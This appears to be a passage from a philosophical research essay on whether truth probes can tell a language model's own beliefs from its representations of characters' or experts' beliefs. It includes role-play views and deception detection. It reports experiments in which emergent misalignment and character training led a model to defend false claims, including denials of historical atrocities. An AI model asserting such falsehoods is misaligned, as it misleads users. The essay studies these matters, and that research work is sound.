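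Herrmann and Levinstein say that accuracy and coherence are not enough, even though most probing methods rely on one or the other. The table applies all four of their criteria to Darwin and to an imaginary panel of present-day experts, to see whether the criteria together could tell a model's belief from its representation of a character's belief.

| Criterion | Darwin's view in 1882 | The experts' view |
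|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | fails on later science, does well on everyday facts | does well, perhaps better than the model's own view |
| Coherence | passes if his opinions are consistent | passes if theirs are |
| Uniformity | passes if the model represents his view in the same way on every subject | passes on the same condition |
| Use | guides the output when the model plays Darwin | guides the output when the model answers as an expert would |

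An accuracy requirement excludes Darwin only on questions he gets wrong, and with better-informed experts it can favour the wrong feature. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, which would excuse an understandable mistake, but decided reasonableness is much harder to test.

Coherence can't separate people who reason consistently. Uniformity would exclude a view that the model represents only when the character is in the prompt, but Mallen and colleagues found that their models represented Bob's answers even in Alice's prompts. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth differently for each subject, and it would then fail the criterion mainly because we couldn't read it.

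Use is the most promising of the four, since researchers can choose a task in which the candidates affect different parts of the output. For example, a model might write a story whose hero believes that mercury is a healthy tonic. The model needs the hero's view to write what he says, but it needs information about mercury's effects to write what happens after he drinks it. Pushing a feature for the hero's view should therefore change what he says, while pushing one for the model's own view should change what happens to him. This would separate the model's view from the hero's, but not from the experts', since experts also know that mercury is poisonous.

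*Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests a way to make that last distinction. It argues that not every representation is a belief, even in a mind that has beliefs, and that beliefs differ from other representations in the standard of correctness they have to meet. For example, a belief that a drug works is mistaken if the drug doesn't work, while a representation of experts' opinion about the drug is mistaken only if the experts think something else.

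This difference could show up when the model learns something new. Suppose researchers give a model convincing evidence that the drug doesn't work, and tell it that the experts haven't seen this evidence and still recommend the drug. A feature for the model's belief should change, while a feature for the experts' opinion should stay the same, even if the two features agreed on every earlier question. The test only works if the evidence convinces the model, which is hard to confirm without already knowing what the model believes.

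### Models that play many characters

All of this assumes that the model has a view of its own to compare with the characters' views. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) questions that assumption. It proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can keep using words such as "knows" and "thinks" without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that a model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, "a superposition of simulacra", rather than playing one definite role at a time.

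The strongest form of the role-play view implies that a model has no beliefs of its own. A model can play Darwin, who believes in the ether, or a modern physicist, who doesn't. On this view, the helpful assistant who answers most questions is a third character, and the model has no belief about the ether apart from what its characters believe.

One reply is that developers have given the assistant a special status. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns a whole range of characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, with its own beliefs and values. "The model's belief" could then mean the assistant's belief. That gives the phrase a definite meaning, but it doesn't make the assistant's view any easier to find without labels, because that view is still only one of several truth-like features a search could return.

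Others reply that characters can be believers. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters, the view that they exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions that persist through a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model in the abstract. On either view, there may be a fact about what each character believes but no fact about what the model believes.

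Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on whether separate conversations differ. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each line of reasoning they asked the model repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. But the answers from one line usually helped to predict those from another. So different runs of a model share much, but not all, of what they treat as likely.

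The role-play view also allows for degrees. According to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), we should hesitate to speak of belief in a system that only exchanges text, partly because it can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. We need less caution as a system gains images, web access and the ability to run code. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) predicts that the gap between playing a role and having the real attribute will narrow as agents gain new abilities. If a model plays someone who thinks a file is in a certain folder, and it then opens that folder, it makes little practical difference that the model is playing a role.

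*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides the most direct evidence against the strongest version. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and used the truth probe to score false statements those characters would have accepted, such as that the ether carries light waves. On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The researchers also had the model assert such a claim, then challenged it to see whether it would defend the claim.

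| Training | Rise in the score of false claims | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

(Emergent misalignment is the broad malice that some models develop after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, in this case giving harmful medical advice. The false claims here were different, and the 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.)

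After training on the 300 answers, the model spoke convincingly as Darwin, but the probe still scored the claim about the ether as false, and the model usually gave it up when challenged. By contrast, it defended 65 percent of the true statements that Darwin would also have accepted. This is hard to explain if the model contains only the views of whichever character it is playing, but it does not show that the probe tracks the model's own beliefs. The probe was trained on labelled modern facts, so it could equally be tracking what the assistant or an expert would think. The researchers also mention coherence and likelihood as possibilities.

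The results for the deeper kinds of training are harder to interpret because that training rotated the truth direction itself, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. Deeper character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, but only when measured with the new probes. The model's behaviour was consistent with the new probes' results, since it denied such truths much more often than before.

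### Evidence and definitions

Evidence could help settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can test whether some truth feature persists through every role a model plays, whether it responds to facts and not to reports of what people think, and whether the model relies on it when it acts. If one feature passed all three tests, it would meet the criteria of nearly every account of belief, and the strongest form of the role-play view would be false. If researchers found a separate feature for each role, with nothing in common, the phrase "what the model believes" would refer to little, although the characters might still have beliefs. Researchers can also extend Smolin and Wilder's study to long tasks and many characters to see how well one number still predicts behaviour.

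Evidence can't settle whether a belief has to be an inner representation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts a representational view, on which a system believes something if and only if it explicitly represents it, with a functional view, on which a belief is whatever best makes sense of behaviour. The paper favours the functional view, partly because it is more liberal. Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss mental representations separately from dispositions to act.

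Two models could give the same answers and take the same actions in every situation but work differently inside. One classifies each statement as true or false and uses that classification whenever the statement matters. The other works out each response separately, with no shared classification. On the functional view, they have the same beliefs; on the representational view, only the first has any. Someone who knew every weight and activation in both models could still hold either view.

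Some questions are partly empirical and partly a matter of definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When a prompt changes a model's answers, experiments can show which features changed and how long the change lasted. But whether a lasting change is a new belief or a very stable role depends on how we define the two.

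We can still choose a definition of belief to suit a purpose. To find out whether an assistant is lying, a researcher needs to know what the assistant in that conversation believes, because it is the one making the assertion. To learn whether a new drug is safe, the researcher wants the best-informed representation in the model, even if that is the model's representation of what an expert believes.
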